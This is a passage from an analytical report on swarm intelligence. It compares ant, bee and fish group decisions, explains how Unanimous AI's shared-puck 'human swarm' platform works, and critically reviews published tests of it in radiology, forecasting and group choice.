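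Their explanation is positive feedback. Each ant that likes a nest recruits others, who recruit more. When the choice is hard, this combines many unreliable inspections and magnifies a slight preference that no ant could be sure of alone. When the choice is easy, a single ant that visits both nests rarely chooses wrong, but a colony may commit to the worse nest before enough ants have seen the better one. National Geographic's *Madness of crowds* reports Sasaki's view that colonies put less effort into comparing options than individuals do. He thought the same might be true of human crowds. His example, that he had just bought the most famous brand of fan without comparing it with others, illustrates the idea but is hardly evidence for it.

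*Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) lists several further differences that other experiments have found between single ants and colonies. Too many options impair the choices of single ants but not of colonies. A decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look better, sways single ants but not colonies. When two nests are alike, single ants take longer to move, while colonies take less time.

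However, comparing a colony with a lone ant is slightly unfair. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* points out that workers rarely make such decisions away from their colony and did not evolve to do so. People often make decisions alone, so a lone person is a harder baseline for a human group to beat.

*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2024) tested longhorn crazy ants and people on the same problem, moving a T-shaped load, scaled to their size, through a maze with two narrow openings. The ants worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. The people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26. In some trials, the human groups were not allowed to speak or gesture, and wore masks and sunglasses to hide their expressions, which made their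 communication more like that of ants.

Larger groups of ants did better than smaller ones. People gained nothing from working in a group, and groups that couldn't communicate did worse than people working alone. Groups that could talk performed about as well as their average member, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*. On average, people did better than ants. Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* announced that the ants had beaten the people, but they did so only in how much they gained from working in a group.

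No ant understands the maze, but a large group keeps moving in one direction long enough to slide along a wall and find an opening. A single ant soon loses its heading. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus that each person understands the puzzle but has a different idea of the sequence of moves. When people couldn't discuss their plans, they settled for the obvious move of pulling towards the exit, which was often wrong.

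That silent condition resembles a human swarm, in which people also pull on a shared object without talking. But the maze requires a series of moves, some of them away from the exit, while a human swarm chooses from a list of answers. Still, the experiment shows that people pulling together in real time can do worse than similar people working alone.

### Fish shoals

Ashley Ward and colleagues reported in 2011 that when mosquitofish had to choose between two arms of a maze, one of which contained a model predator, larger shoals avoided the predator more often and decided faster. Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017) note in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* that models of fish schools choosing between food sources show the same switch from deadlock to a choice between two equal options as the bee equations.

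The biologist Christos Ioannou argued in a 2017 review that such results don't establish swarm intelligence, because researchers rarely rule out simpler explanations. One is that a larger shoal is more likely to include a fish that knows what to do, and the others follow it. If one fish in ten notices the predator in time, a shoal of eight contains at least one such fish 57% of the time. Another explanation is that each fish performs better in company, for example because it is less frightened and spends less time watching for danger.

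To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to test the same fish alone and together, and compare the shoal with its best member. That is difficult when isolation itself makes a fish behave strangely. Ioannou objected that all three explanations predict that performance improves with group size, so finding such an improvement can't decide between them, though he didn't deny that fish shoals can have distributed intelligence. The same objection applies to a human swarm that beats its average member.

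An experiment on golden shiners, which Andrew Berdahl, Ioannou and colleagues published in 2013, comes closer. Shiners prefer the dark, and the researchers projected moving patches of shade into their tank. Single fish were poor at finding their way towards darker water. They mainly swam faster in the light and slower in the shade. In a school, these changes in speed were enough to turn the whole group towards the shade, because fish on the bright side sped up, those on the dark side slowed down, and they all stayed close together. Larger schools tracked the shade better. It is hard to credit this to an expert fish, since lone fish responded so weakly to the direction of the shade.

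### Copied errors and circular mills

Copying neighbours spreads mistakes through a group as well as information. In 2008 Ward and colleagues pulled a replica stickleback through a tank past a model predator. A lone stickleback often followed the replica past the predator. Groups of four or eight mostly ignored one replica, but two replicas could lead them past it. Waiting until several others have moved works like a quorum, which protects a fish from one neighbour's mistake but not from a mistake that several neighbours share.

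Army ants, which are nearly blind and follow scent trails, sometimes lack even that protection. If a column loses the main trail and its leaders come across their own tracks, the ants can form a circular mill, walking in a loop and strengthening the scent with each lap. The naturalist William Beebe described one in Guyana in 1921 that was about 370 metres around. An ant needed two and a half hours to complete a lap, and the mill lasted two days, during which many of the ants died. Each ant was following a rule that normally works, and none could detect that the trail was a loop. Fish schools also form rotating mills, but these don't seem to harm the fish.

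Some ant groups escape such traps because not all their members conform. According to CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, teams of ants carrying a load can get stuck in dead ends until individuals who know the way steer them out. Honeybees have a different safeguard. Every recruit inspects the cavity before she dances, while an army ant on a trail has nothing comparable to inspect.

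### How far a swarm resembles a brain

Seeley and colleagues looked for cross-inhibition in bees because models of the brain included it. They compare a swarm with a model that the psychologists Marius Usher and James McClelland published in 2001. In that model, groups of neurons gather noisy evidence for different options. Evidence leaks away over time, each group inhibits the others, and the first to reach a threshold determines the choice. In the swarm, scouts correspond to neurons, abandonment to leakage and the quorum to the threshold. The comparison deserves some credit for leading biologists to cross-inhibition, which they could then observe in bees.

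The likeness extends to some patterns in behaviour. Under Weber's law in psychology, the smallest difference a person can notice grows in proportion to the size of the things being compared, so one extra candle is easier to notice beside two than beside two hundred. Pais and colleagues found a similar pattern in the bee equations, where the strength of stop-signalling determines how large a difference the swarm needs. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* (2018) extends this approach by treating a whole colony as a single organism responding to a stimulus. Both results come from models and still need to be confirmed in experiments with bees.

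But the match is between one decision swarms make and one kind of decision brains make, choosing among a few options based on perceptual evidence. It doesn't extend to language, planning or most of what people mean by intelligence. Pais and colleagues also observe that their equations have the same form as those for chemical reactions and might describe a single cell switching between foods. If the same mathematics fits a cell, the fact that it fits both swarms and brains is little evidence of how intelligent swarms are.

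Bees also differ from neurons in how much they can do alone. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* notes that animals often face much the same problems alone and in groups, and that each member already has many of the abilities a group needs. A neuron can't do any of the brain's tasks by itself, so nobody needs an experiment to show that a brain outperforms a neuron. But a scout bee can find and judge a cavity by itself, and a person can answer a question. Researchers therefore have to measure whether bees or people do better together than separately, and can't infer it from the comparison with brains.

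### From colonies to people and machines

Bee and ant colonies have three advantages that a group of people or software agents may lack. The most basic is a common interest. Feinerman, quoted by SciTechDaily, describes the ants in a nest as sisters in a society where "cooperation greatly outweighs competition". Worker bees seldom reproduce, so their genes survive mainly through the colony, and a scout gains nothing by persuading the swarm to choose a bad home, whereas a manager can gain a lot by persuading a committee to back a bad project. An organiser can bring people's interests closer together by paying everyone according to the group's accuracy, and the designer of a group of agents can give them all the same goal. But a shared goal doesn't correct the tendency of agents that run on the same model to make the same mistakes.

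The second advantage is that bees' signals are simple, take effort and can be checked. A bee performs a waggle dance after flying to the site, and the dance conveys little beyond direction, distance and enthusiasm. A bee therefore can't argue eloquently for a poor site as a person can, and a language model can write a persuasive paragraph for either side using very little compute. A designer could restrict members to simple signals or limit how often they send them. It is harder to reproduce the checking that makes the dance trustworthy, because other bees can visit the site themselves. A forecaster can't inspect a match that hasn't been played, and a person who follows the crowd learns what others think but nothing new about the match.

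The third is a long history of selection on one task. In a simulation by Seeley, Visscher and Passino, raising the quorum made bees' decisions slower but more accurate, with a good balance at 15 to 20 bees. Real swarms start to prepare for flight at 10 to 20. Simulated swarms took longer to reach a quorum when dancing faded faster than it does in nature. When it faded more slowly, decisions often failed because several sites reached a quorum at once.

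The rules therefore work well partly because natural selection has adjusted their settings for choosing tree cavities. A different problem would need different settings, so a designer who copies the rules for forecasting or medical diagnosis has to find suitable ones by trial and error. That means testing the group on the kind of question it will face and comparing its results with what its members could have achieved without it.

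## How a human swarm steers a shared pointer to an answer

Bees signal with a waggle dance, so a designer who wants to copy them has to give people another way to signal. In *Methods and systems for real-time closed-loop collaborative intelligence*, a patent application he filed in 2015, Rosenberg (2016) modelled the screen on a spirit board, a parlour game in which several people rest their fingers on a small puck that seems to spell out replies by itself. His online groups also spelled their answers letter by letter. By 2016 the platform, then called UNU and later Swarm, could offer them a ring of ready-made answers instead.

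### One decision, step by step

Rosenberg (2018), in *Dynamic systems for optimization of real-time collaborative intelligence*, a later patent, adds most of the numbers to the two-page description he published in 2016. A decision runs like this:

1. A question appears on every user's screen, with up to six answers at the corners of a hexagon and the puck in the centre. One corner often holds "Bad question", so that the group can reject what somebody has asked.
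2. After a short countdown, each user moves a magnet-shaped cursor near the puck. The magnet's position sets the direction of the pull, and the pull is stronger the closer the magnet is to the puck's rim.
3. Each user's computer sends the pull to a central server as a vector, which is a direction and a strength.
4. The server adds up the vectors, works out how the puck moves and sends its new position to every screen, about 60 times a second.
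5. Users watch the puck and keep, redirect or weaken their pull, and the server repeats its calculation.
6. If the puck stays over one answer for three to five seconds, that is the group's answer. If this hasn't happened within 60 seconds, the platform records "no consensus".

When a group failed to agree on an answer, an early version announced "brain freeze!" and could take points from everyone, which gave users a reason to agree even if they weren't persuaded.

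Most decisions take much less than a minute. In *Analysis of Human Behaviors in Real-Time Swarms*, Willcox, Rosenberg and Domnauer had ten groups of just over 20 people rate the importance of 25 school subjects. The groups reached an answer all 250 times, in 18.8 seconds on average. Participants spent about 80% of the time pulling for their first choice, and 44% of them switched at least once, usually towards the group's median.

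### The equation of motion

Rosenberg doesn't print an equation, but a puck with mass, damping and friction obeys Newton's second law with drag:

m × d²x/dt² = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ − c × dx/dt

Here x is the puck's position, m is its simulated mass, and c combines damping and friction into a drag that grows with speed. F₁ is the first user's pull at that moment, and w₁ is the weight the server gives it. In the simplest version, every weight is 1. If every pull keeps the same strength and direction, the puck speeds up until drag balances them. When the group changes its mind, the puck's momentum carries it on for a while before it turns.

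The server can raise m and c as the group grows. If it raises both in proportion to the number of users, dividing the equation by that number turns the sum of the pulls into their average. A hundred people split 60 to 40 then move the puck exactly as ten people split six to four would. So at any instant the server works much like a poll, and anything a human swarm adds must come from how people change their pulls as they watch.

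*Artificial Swarm Intelligence* (Rosenberg and Willcox, 2019) describes 87 Republican voters forecasting their party's 2016 presidential nominee. Marco Rubio had the most support at the start. Some of the people pulling for Rubio and Ted Cruz then switched, and after 20 seconds the puck reached Donald Trump.

### Why the position of an answer can matter

Averaging the directions in which users pull can give a different result from counting votes. In an example made up for this report, ten users pull equally hard on a puck at the centre of the screen. Four pull towards an answer at 0 degrees (right), three towards one at 120 degrees (upper left), and three towards one at 180 degrees (left). The horizontal pulls add up to 4 − 1.5 − 3 = −0.5, and the vertical ones to 3 × 0.866 = 2.6. The net force points to about 101 degrees, so the puck sets off closest to the direction of the answer at 120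 degrees, although the answer at 0 degrees has the most supporters.

If nobody changes their mind, the group runs out of time before the puck reaches an answer. Each user pulls with steady force toward their chosen answer, so the puck settles where its total distance from the ten users' answers is smallest, roughly halfway from the centre to the answer at 120. If two of the users at 180 switch to 120, the puck reaches 120. But if just one user at 180 switches to 0 instead, the puck eventually goes to 0, because an answer with half the pull wins wherever it is, provided the other half is divided between different directions. The placement of answers therefore matters most when none has majority support, and it matters partly because it shapes what undecided users see.

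Rosenberg calls this problem "positional bias". His 2018 patent identifies the same layout, with two neighbouring answers and a third opposite one of them. He also identifies a worse case, in which three equal factions each want a different one of three neighbouring answers. The outer two factions cancel each other's sideways pull, so the puck heads for the middle answer, which can win with a third of the support.

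Rosenberg's remedy is a weak force that pulls the puck back towards the centre and grows with distance, up to 16% of the group's full strength. He calculates that, with three neighbouring answers, the puck then stalls before it reaches the middle one. By the same geometry, it stalls about 73% of the way there, more than three times closer to the middle answer than to either of the others. The force therefore reduces the bias towards the middle answer but doesn't remove it. Rosenberg adds that users reduce the bias further by swinging their magnets sideways to block an answer they dislike.

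Four equal factions can also bias the puck, because their pulls cancel in only three of the fifteen ways to choose four corners of a hexagon. If the four answers are neighbours, the puck drifts towards the middle two. He also writes that four equal factions cause no such bias because they always form two pairs on opposing sides of the puck, but they do so in only those three arrangements.

The restoring force also changes how much agreement the group needs, so whoever sets the force chooses that threshold. When two factions pull in opposite directions at full strength, a force of 16% means the larger one needs more than 58% of the users to win. Rosenberg describes one version that switches the force off when there are fewer than three factions, and another that makes it strong enough to require 80% agreement.

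Rosenberg and Willcox say the placement of answers has no significant effect "in the vast majority of situations". They write that the software checks four times a second which answers lie on the same side of the puck and corrects for this, but they give neither the formula nor a test. A simple test would be to ask similar groups the same question with the answers at different corners.

Willcox and colleagues attribute the difference to interaction rather than to the interface or layout, based on indirect evidence. Their participants' first pulls matched their survey answers, and the answers diverged only later. This doesn't rule out a placement effect, because placement acts through the puck's movement, which has barely begun at the first pull.

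### What is published and what is secret

An outsider could build a working human swarm from the published descriptions. Willcox and colleagues have also released data on more than 350 decisions and some of their analysis code. But the patents list many alternative designs without identifying which ones the commercial service uses. *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists* (Shah, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), a study that used the platform at the University of California, San Francisco, describes its algorithm as proprietary.

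The biggest gap is in how the system weights users. In the 2018 patent, Rosenberg scores each user's "synchronicity" from +1, for pulling in the same direction as the group, to −1, for pulling the opposite way. Users with high scores gain influence over later questions, and users with low scores lose it. In the ten-user illustration, the four supporters of the most popular answer pull slightly more than 90 degrees away from the group's net force, so at that moment they score below zero. The scheme rewards agreement whether or not the group is right. Someone who often sees what everyone else has missed would lose influence, and the people who gained it would tend to share the same errors.

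Later versions also adjust users' influence during a decision, which is the subject of *Methods and systems for modifying user influence during a collaborative session* (Rosenberg, 2019). According to Willcox and colleagues, the software infers each person's conviction from their behaviour and continually adjusts the strength of their magnet to match. Shah and colleagues list some of the factors the algorithm considers, including participants' first preferences, how consistently they pull, and whether the answers have a natural order. None of these accounts gives the formula. That makes experiments harder to interpret, because an organiser could also give confident or consistent people more weight in an ordinary survey. If a weighted human swarm beats an unweighted poll, the weighting may explain some of the difference.

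The method for calculating a probability from a swarm is public. In a forecast or diagnosis, the answers can be ranges such as "0–5%" and "5–25%". The puck selects one range, but the software computes a more precise probability from how hard people pulled towards each range while the puck moved. Rosenberg and Willcox square the total pull towards each range, divide each square by the sum of the squares, and use the results to weight the midpoints of the ranges. Suppose 60% of the pull goes to "5–25%", whose midpoint is 15%, and 40% to "0–5%", whose midpoint is 2.5%. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, so the weights are about 69% and 31%, and the probability is 11.2%. Without squaring it would be 10%. Squaring gives extra weight to the range with the stronger pull, and Rosenberg and Willcox don't explain why that should make the estimate more accurate.

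They also give each answer a "Brainpower" score between 0 and 1, based on how quickly the group converged and how closely its pulls aligned, and interpret it as the swarm's confidence. The score measures agreement, so a group whose members share a misconception could score very highly.

### How closely the puck imitates bees

| | Honeybee swarm | Human swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Finding options | Scouts search for sites | The asker or the users list answers before the pulling starts |
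| What a member perceives | Nearby dances and the sites she visits | The puck, which responds to everyone at once |
| Showing strong support | More dance circuits | A magnet held close to the puck |
| Fading of support | Dances shorten after each trip | The pull weakens if the user doesn't keep up with the puck |
| Opposing an option | Stop signals make rival dancers quit | Pulling elsewhere cancels part of a rival's pull |
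| Changing sides | A recruit inspects the new site first | A user can switch without new evidence |
| Deciding | A quorum of scouts gathers at one site | The puck stays over one answer for a few seconds |

The weakest match is between opposing pulls and stop signals. Rosenberg argues that a user who pulls towards one answer also holds the puck back from the others, and that this mix of support and suppression makes deadlock less likely. But in the bee equations, stop signals break a tie by returning scouts to the uncommitted pool. A pull on the puck doesn't change anyone else's commitment, so two equal and opposite factions hold it still until somebody changes their mind.

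The suppression also depends on the layout. When the puck is at the centre, a pull towards one corner helps each neighbouring corner with half its strength and works against the other three. Bees, by contrast, don't help a rival site just because it lies in a similar direction.

Every user sees the puck's movements almost at once, so a human swarm can coordinate in seconds. But an early misleading movement also reaches everyone, whereas a misleading dance reaches only part of a bee swarm.

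Published accounts differ on whether users can see each other's pulls on the puck. Willcox and colleagues write that they can. Rosenberg describes a replay that reveals all the magnets after the decision, and Shah and colleagues write that their participants could not see one another's preferences. The difference could affect behaviour, because a nearly motionless puck might mean that the group is evenly split or that hardly anyone is pulling, and only users who can see the other magnets can tell which.

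People also don't scout for new evidence during a decision. Shah and colleagues gave their radiologists 60 seconds to study each knee scan and then up to 60 seconds to pull the puck. A radiologist could tell from the puck that colleagues disagreed, but not what they had noticed on the scan.

### Whether a human swarm is artificial intelligence

In a 2015 essay, Rosenberg described human swarming as the first human-in-the-loop approach to AI. He argues that software creates a feedback loop people didn't evolve to form, and that the connected group then reaches answers as a single entity. Rosenberg and Willcox call a swarm a "brain of brains" and insist it is a form of intelligence rather than a statistical method. The early interface encouraged users to see it that way by announcing results as if a character had spoken. When a group chose a film, for example, the result read "UNUM says: Gremlins".

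The objection is that the 2016 server does not reason about the question. It adds up pulls and moves a puck, and a spirit board's wooden puck combines pulls without a computer. All the knowledge of films, elections or knees comes from the participants. On this view, a human swarm is an interface for group decisions, like a show of hands. Shah and colleagues treat it in much the same way, discussing it alongside majority voting and the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds. They use "AI" for a neural network applied to the same scans.

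A trained neural network stores the ability to judge in its weights and no longer needs its trainers to use it. The 2016 puck stores nothing comparable, although Rosenberg could reply that an artificial neuron also does little more than add up weighted inputs. Later versions do include AI in the ordinary sense, such as a neural network that learned from thousands of earlier swarms to estimate how strongly a group supports its answer. But that network learned how people behave when they pull on a puck, and the people still supply the judgment about the question itself. "A human group with a computer interface, sometimes assisted by AI" is therefore a more accurate description than "an artificial intelligence".

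Calling a human swarm an AI can change how people use its answers, though not how accurate those answers are. A hospital might count an AI's reading of a scan as a second opinion, but if the reading came from a swarm of the same radiologists who had already examined the scan, the hospital would be counting their judgment twice. The label also affects how people evaluate the swarm, since they tend to compare an AI with individual experts or other machines rather than with an average of the swarm members' individual answers. Rosenberg argues that human swarming is a safer form of AI, but whatever it is called, a swarm can replace a riskier system only if it can do the same work.

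## What the tests of pointer-based human swarms show

In most tests of human swarms, the members of a group answer a set of questions separately and then answer them again together with the puck. Reports usually compare the swarm with its average member. It is more useful to compare the swarm with the combined separate answers of the same people, because averaging or voting already beats the average member, as the potato guesses showed.

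### Chest X-rays

*Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of 13 radiologists from Stanford and Duke universities, in groups of seven and six. Both groups used the same 50 chest X-rays to judge how likely each patient was to have pneumonia. For each X-ray, the radiologists first gave individual probabilities privately, then used the puck to settle on one together, usually in 15 to 60 seconds.

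| | Correct | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 76% | 0.785 | 0.179 |
| Averaged probabilities | 80% | 0.853 | 0.140 |
| Human swarm | 84% | 0.868 | 0.134 |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher probability of pneumonia to a random patient who has it than to a random patient who doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, so lower is better.

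The swarms made a third fewer errors than the average radiologist, but averaging the radiologists' probabilities achieved half of that improvement. The swarms beat the averages by two X-rays out of 50 in each group. Patel and colleagues pool the groups and mark the resulting difference, four readings out of 100, as significant at the 5% level. But even if the swarms corrected four of the averages' errors and added none, chance would produce that result about 6% of the time, as often as four coin tosses all land heads. Patel and colleagues don't mark the differences in AUC or Brier score as significant.

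The swarms had a clearer lead in the average distance between the probability and the truth, at 0.233 compared with 0.264 for averaged probabilities. But squaring the pulls tends to push the swarm's probabilities toward 0 or 1, and a researcher could adjust an ordinary average in a similar way.

The radiologists also got a second look at each case, because they pulled the puck just after studying the X-ray individually. None of them gave a second individual probability for comparison, so some of the four extra correct readings may have come from thinking again.

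The choice of X-rays made the test easier for everyone. Patel and colleagues counted a patient as having pneumonia only if the hospital's radiologist had originally seen it on the X-ray and the patient then improved on antibiotics, and as free of pneumonia only if that radiologist had ruled it out and a CT scan agreed. This makes the diagnoses used to score the test more reliable, but it excludes X-rays that the hospital's radiologist misread, which are the ones a whole group is most likely to misread.

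The study also included two neural networks. CheXNet got 70% of the X-rays right, and CheXMax, the same network retrained on better data, got 82%. CheXMax ranked the patients better than the swarms did, with an AUC of 0.938. The study used models available in 2019, so it is weak evidence of how radiologists compare with AI now.

Patel and colleagues then combined CheXMax with the swarms. CheXMax diagnosed pneumonia whenever its output was above about 4%, and they gave the swarms the 20 X-rays with outputs between 2.5% and 5.5%. They report the combined accuracy as 91% in one place and 92% in another. Their counts support 91%, because the swarms changed 11 of CheXMax's diagnoses, 10 of them correctly, for a net gain of nine correct readings per hundred.

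The 11 changes involved only seven X-rays, which both groups had judged and CheXMax had weakly flagged as pneumonia. Patel and colleagues don't report choosing the 2.5% to 5.5% band in advance, though they show that other cut-offs also helped. Their result is good evidence that radiologists and CheXMax made different mistakes, but it isn't evidence that the puck helped, because they didn't try using the radiologists' averaged probabilities for the same 20 X-rays instead.

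### Knee scans

Shah and colleagues, none of whom worked for Unanimous AI, tested three specialists on knee scans from 36 patients. The specialists looked for damage to the meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee, first separately and then as a swarm after a 15-day gap. The patients also had knee surgery, and the surgeons' notes served as the correct answers.

| | Normal knees recognised (of 15) | Damaged knees recognised (of 21) | Total (of 36) |
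|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 (13.3%) | 21 (100%) | 23 |
| Most confident specialist | 5 (33.3%) | 20 (95.2%) | 25 |
| Human swarm | 8 (53.3%) | 19 (90.4%) | 27 |

The specialists tended to see damage where the surgeons found none, and voting can't remove an error that most voters share. As a swarm they recognised six more normal knees but missed two damaged ones. Whether that is better for patients depends on how much worse it is to miss an injury than to report one that isn't there.

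Five trainee radiologists showed the same pattern. They recognised none of the normal knees by majority vote and five as a swarm, though the swarm failed to agree on one scan. A swarm of three of the same trainees recognised three normal knees.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few scans to show a statistically significant advantage for the swarm over individuals or majority votes. They also didn't ask anyone to reread the scans alone after the 15 days, so they can't separate the effect of the swarm from that of a second reading.

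The layout of the answers might also have helped the swarm recognise normal knees. Four of the six answers each named a single part of the meniscus and a fifth covered damage in several parts, so specialists who saw damage in different places pulled in different directions, while those who saw no damage all pulled towards "None". Shah and colleagues didn't test for this.

The surgeons' notes are also open to dispute as a standard. Shah and colleagues point out that surgeons have a narrow view of the joint, and the most senior radiologist judged only eight of the 36 knees normal. With that radiologist's readings as the standard, the five trainees' swarm still recognised half the normal knees, while their majority vote recognised none.

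Both medical teams suggest using swarms to label scans for training AI. Swarming would require several specialists to be online at the same time, while averaging would let each work when convenient. For chest X-rays, swarming's advantage over averaging was about two scans in 50.

### Markets, football and sweaters

The market forecasts are stronger evidence for human swarms. Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019), in *"Human Swarming" Amplifies Accuracy and ROI when Forecasting Financial Markets*, asked groups of 7 to 36 active traders whether the prices of the S&P 500, gold, gold-mining shares and crude oil would be higher or lower three days later. Every Tuesday for 19 weeks, the traders answered a survey and then forecast the same prices as a swarm.

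Individual traders were right 56.6% of the time, the most popular answer 66.2% and the swarm 77.0%. The paper reports 76 forecasts, but the last two percentages match 49 and 57 correct out of 74. On that count, the swarm got eight more forecasts right than the most popular answer did, a difference with a reported p-value of 0.022. When the four prices were tested separately, the difference was significant only for the S&P 500. Gold and gold-mining shares also often move together, so the forecasts provide less evidence than 74 unrelated ones would.

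A second look at an X-ray can reveal something new, but thinking twice probably helps less with predicting next Friday's oil price, so this study is better evidence than the X-ray study that the interaction itself added something. The financial advantage is less certain. In a simulation, following the swarm earned 13.3% over the 19 weeks and following the most popular answer earned 8.9%, but the p-value for the difference in returns was 0.077. Schumann and colleagues give the individuals' return as 0.7% in the summary and 3.6% in the main text.

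Later descriptions exaggerate the advantage. The swarm was 36% more accurate than individual traders and 16% more accurate than the most popular answer, but *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, a later company paper, gives the gain for financial traders as 36% "compared to survey aggregation". *Amplifying Prediction Accuracy using Swarm A.I.* (2017) also overstates the gain. Individual football fans predicted 55% of 50 English Premier League matches correctly and the swarms 72%, which the paper calls "131% amplification", although the swarms were 31% more accurate.

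In *Sales Forecasting, Polls vs Swarms*, Willcox, Rosenberg and Schumann asked 13 young women to predict, both in a survey and as a swarm, how eight new sweaters would rank in sales. The swarm's top four sold 23.7% more than the survey's top four (p = 0.0497). The swarm's full ranking was also much closer to actual sales, with a rank correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.29 for the survey (1 is a perfect match).

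But the survey asked only for a ranking, while the swarm first rated how trendy each sweater was and how widely it would appeal, and then eliminated the sweaters one at a time. A survey with the same steps might have done better too. The p-value accounts for chance in which women answered the survey, but not for how much a second swarm's ranking might have differed.

### Reading faces

*Amplifying the Social Intelligence of Teams Through Human Swarming*, by Askay, Metcalf and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment with 302 students in 61 teams of three to six. Researchers from California Polytechnic State University ran it with Rosenberg and Willcox of Unanimous AI. The students took a test, first alone and then as swarms, in which they chose which of four words described the expression in each of 35 photographs of people's eyes.

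The average student scored 23.96 and the average swarm 29.65. Choosing each team's most popular answer scored 25.92, but this counts every tie as wrong. With small teams choosing among four words, the votes tied on 12% of the questions, compared with 0.6% for the swarms. When Askay and colleagues gave tied votes partial credit, as if the team had picked one of the tied answers at random, the voting score rose to 28.23. This reduced the swarms' lead from 3.7 points to 1.4, which is still statistically significant (p < 0.002).

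Even this comparison may favour the swarms. Only 266 of the 302 students completed the test alone, so some teams probably had fewer people in the vote than in the swarm. The swarms also answered questions that their members had already seen, although the students didn't learn their scores between the two tests.

The average swarm scored better than 93% of the individual students. Askay and colleagues don't compare each swarm with its own best member, but the best of five students picked at random would on average score better than about 83% of students. So the swarms may often have beaten their best members, as Rosenberg's stronger claim requires. To confirm this, the researchers would need each team's scores and a control for taking the test twice.

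### Groups with conflicting interests

Rosenberg and Willcox, in *Artificial Swarms find Social Optima*, tested whether groups would choose the option that paid them the most in total, rather than testing accuracy. They divided 170 people into seven groups and asked each group to choose one of three fruits, 100 times. Each choice paid real money, up to 25 cents a person, but each group was split into two parts with different payouts, and members knew only their own part's payouts.

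In one example, an apple pays 20 cents to members of part A and 5 to members of part B, an orange pays 5 and 15, and a grape pays nothing and 10. If the parts are the same size, the apple pays the most on average, at 12.5 cents to the orange's 10. But a plurality vote, in which each person names a favourite, ties the apple with the orange. A Borda count, which gives points for each place in people's rankings, chooses the orange because part B ranks the apple last. So does the Condorcet method, which compares the fruits in pairs.

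The swarms found the best choice 82% of the time, compared with 62.5% for plurality, 60.3% for Condorcet and 58.3% for Borda. Rosenberg and Willcox worked out the votes from the payouts instead of holding real ones, and counted a tie between two fruits as half a success if one of them was the best. More than half of the plurality votes were ties. The swarms could try again if they failed to agree.

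None of the three voting methods records how strongly people prefer one fruit to another, while a swarm member can show it by pulling harder. A group that failed twice earned nothing, so people with little at stake also had a reason to give way. The experiment is good evidence that human swarms can find compromises that ranked votes miss. But a fairer test would compare the swarm with a vote that adds up people's ratings of each fruit. If everybody rated the fruits by their payouts, such a vote would find the best choice every time, though in practice people might exaggerate.

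The members already knew their own payouts and had to find a good compromise among them, which is a different skill from diagnosing pneumonia.

### A test from outside the company

Apart from the knee study, the only published test of Unanimous AI's method by someone outside the company seems to be a master's thesis from Erasmus University Rotterdam, *The wisdom of the crowd versus the power of the swarm* (Magoulas, 2023). Magoulas used the company's platform, and the company trained him on it. He recruited 48 friends, relatives and acquaintances to answer ten questions, such as what percentage of the world's population is left-handed.

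The participants used a newer version of the platform with a slider instead of a puck. They had 25 seconds to answer each question alone and another 25 to revise their answer while watching the others' answers move. Magoulas compared the group's average before and after the revisions.

The average moved closer to the truth on five questions and further away on four, and its error stayed the same on one. Across all ten, its mean error fell from about 9.9 percentage points to 9.0. Most of that improvement came from a question about the share of the world's population that the British Empire ruled, where the error fell from 16.8 points to 9.3. Without that question, the mean error barely changed, from 9.2 to 9.0.

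The members themselves improved more. Their average error fell from 15.7 points to 12.7 overall, and it fell on nine of the ten questions. This resembles the Zurich experiment, in which seeing others' guesses made individuals more accurate but did not much improve the group.

Magoulas concludes that swarming reduced errors, partly because all three statistically significant changes in the group's average were improvements. His results are too mixed to support much confidence in that conclusion. One of the three improvements was on a training question, and he thinks some participants were just playing with the slider during it. He also told everyone to move the slider at least two points from where it started, which may have pushed some people away from good answers. On the question about the share of the planet covered by water, where the first average was almost exactly right, 18 of the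 48 participants moved the slider by exactly two points.

A test of one group answering ten questions is too small to show that the puck doesn't work. It does suggest that just letting people watch one another's answers doesn't reliably produce the gains the company reports.

### The Kentucky Derby and the Oscars

Human swarms became famous in 2016, when a swarm of 20 racing fans correctly predicted the first four finishers of the Kentucky Derby in order, a bet that paid 540 to 1. A year later, the racetrack made Unanimous AI an official partner, and the company assembled a swarm of experts. Morris (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Fails on Kentucky Derby Predictions*, reports that the swarm's top three horses finished fourth, eighth and tenth, while its fourth choice won. Unanimous AI pointed out in *Swarming the Kentucky Derby* that the swarm had still named two of the first four horses,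 compared with 1.6 for the average expert, and added that "some outcomes are just not predictable".

Judging the 2016 success requires knowing how many other forecasts the company made, but it doesn't seem to have published a complete list. Unanimous AI's blog page *Wisdom of Crowds* shows 277 posts in the category "Sports Predictions", though a post may contain several forecasts or none. If someone with no special skill made 277 predictions, each with a 1 in 541 chance of success, there would be a 40% chance that at least one came true. This shows why one spectacular success is weak evidence, but it isn't an estimate of how lucky the company was, because most of its predictions were surely easier than that.

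The company's publicity also favours its successes. Unanimous AI's *2016 Year in Predictions* (2016) describes how a swarm correctly predicted in August that the Chicago Cubs would win baseball's World Series. The Boston Globe had published the forecast in advance, so the company couldn't have altered it, but that doesn't show how many other forecasts failed. After Donald Trump won the 2016 presidential election, Unanimous AI wrote that its users might not be completely surprised. Its last swarm before the election had correctly predicted that Hillary Clinton would win the popular vote.

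The Oscars are a better test because the company has predicted them year after year. According to Digital Trends, a swarm of seven people got 11 of 15 awards right in 2016. The company reports accuracy of 94% in 2018, 88% in 2020, 87.5% in 2023 and 88% in 2025, generally for 16 awards. The results are consistently good, but the company compares them with those of newspaper critics. Many Oscars go to the favourite, so the comparison should include the betting favourites and the most popular choices of the swarm's own members.

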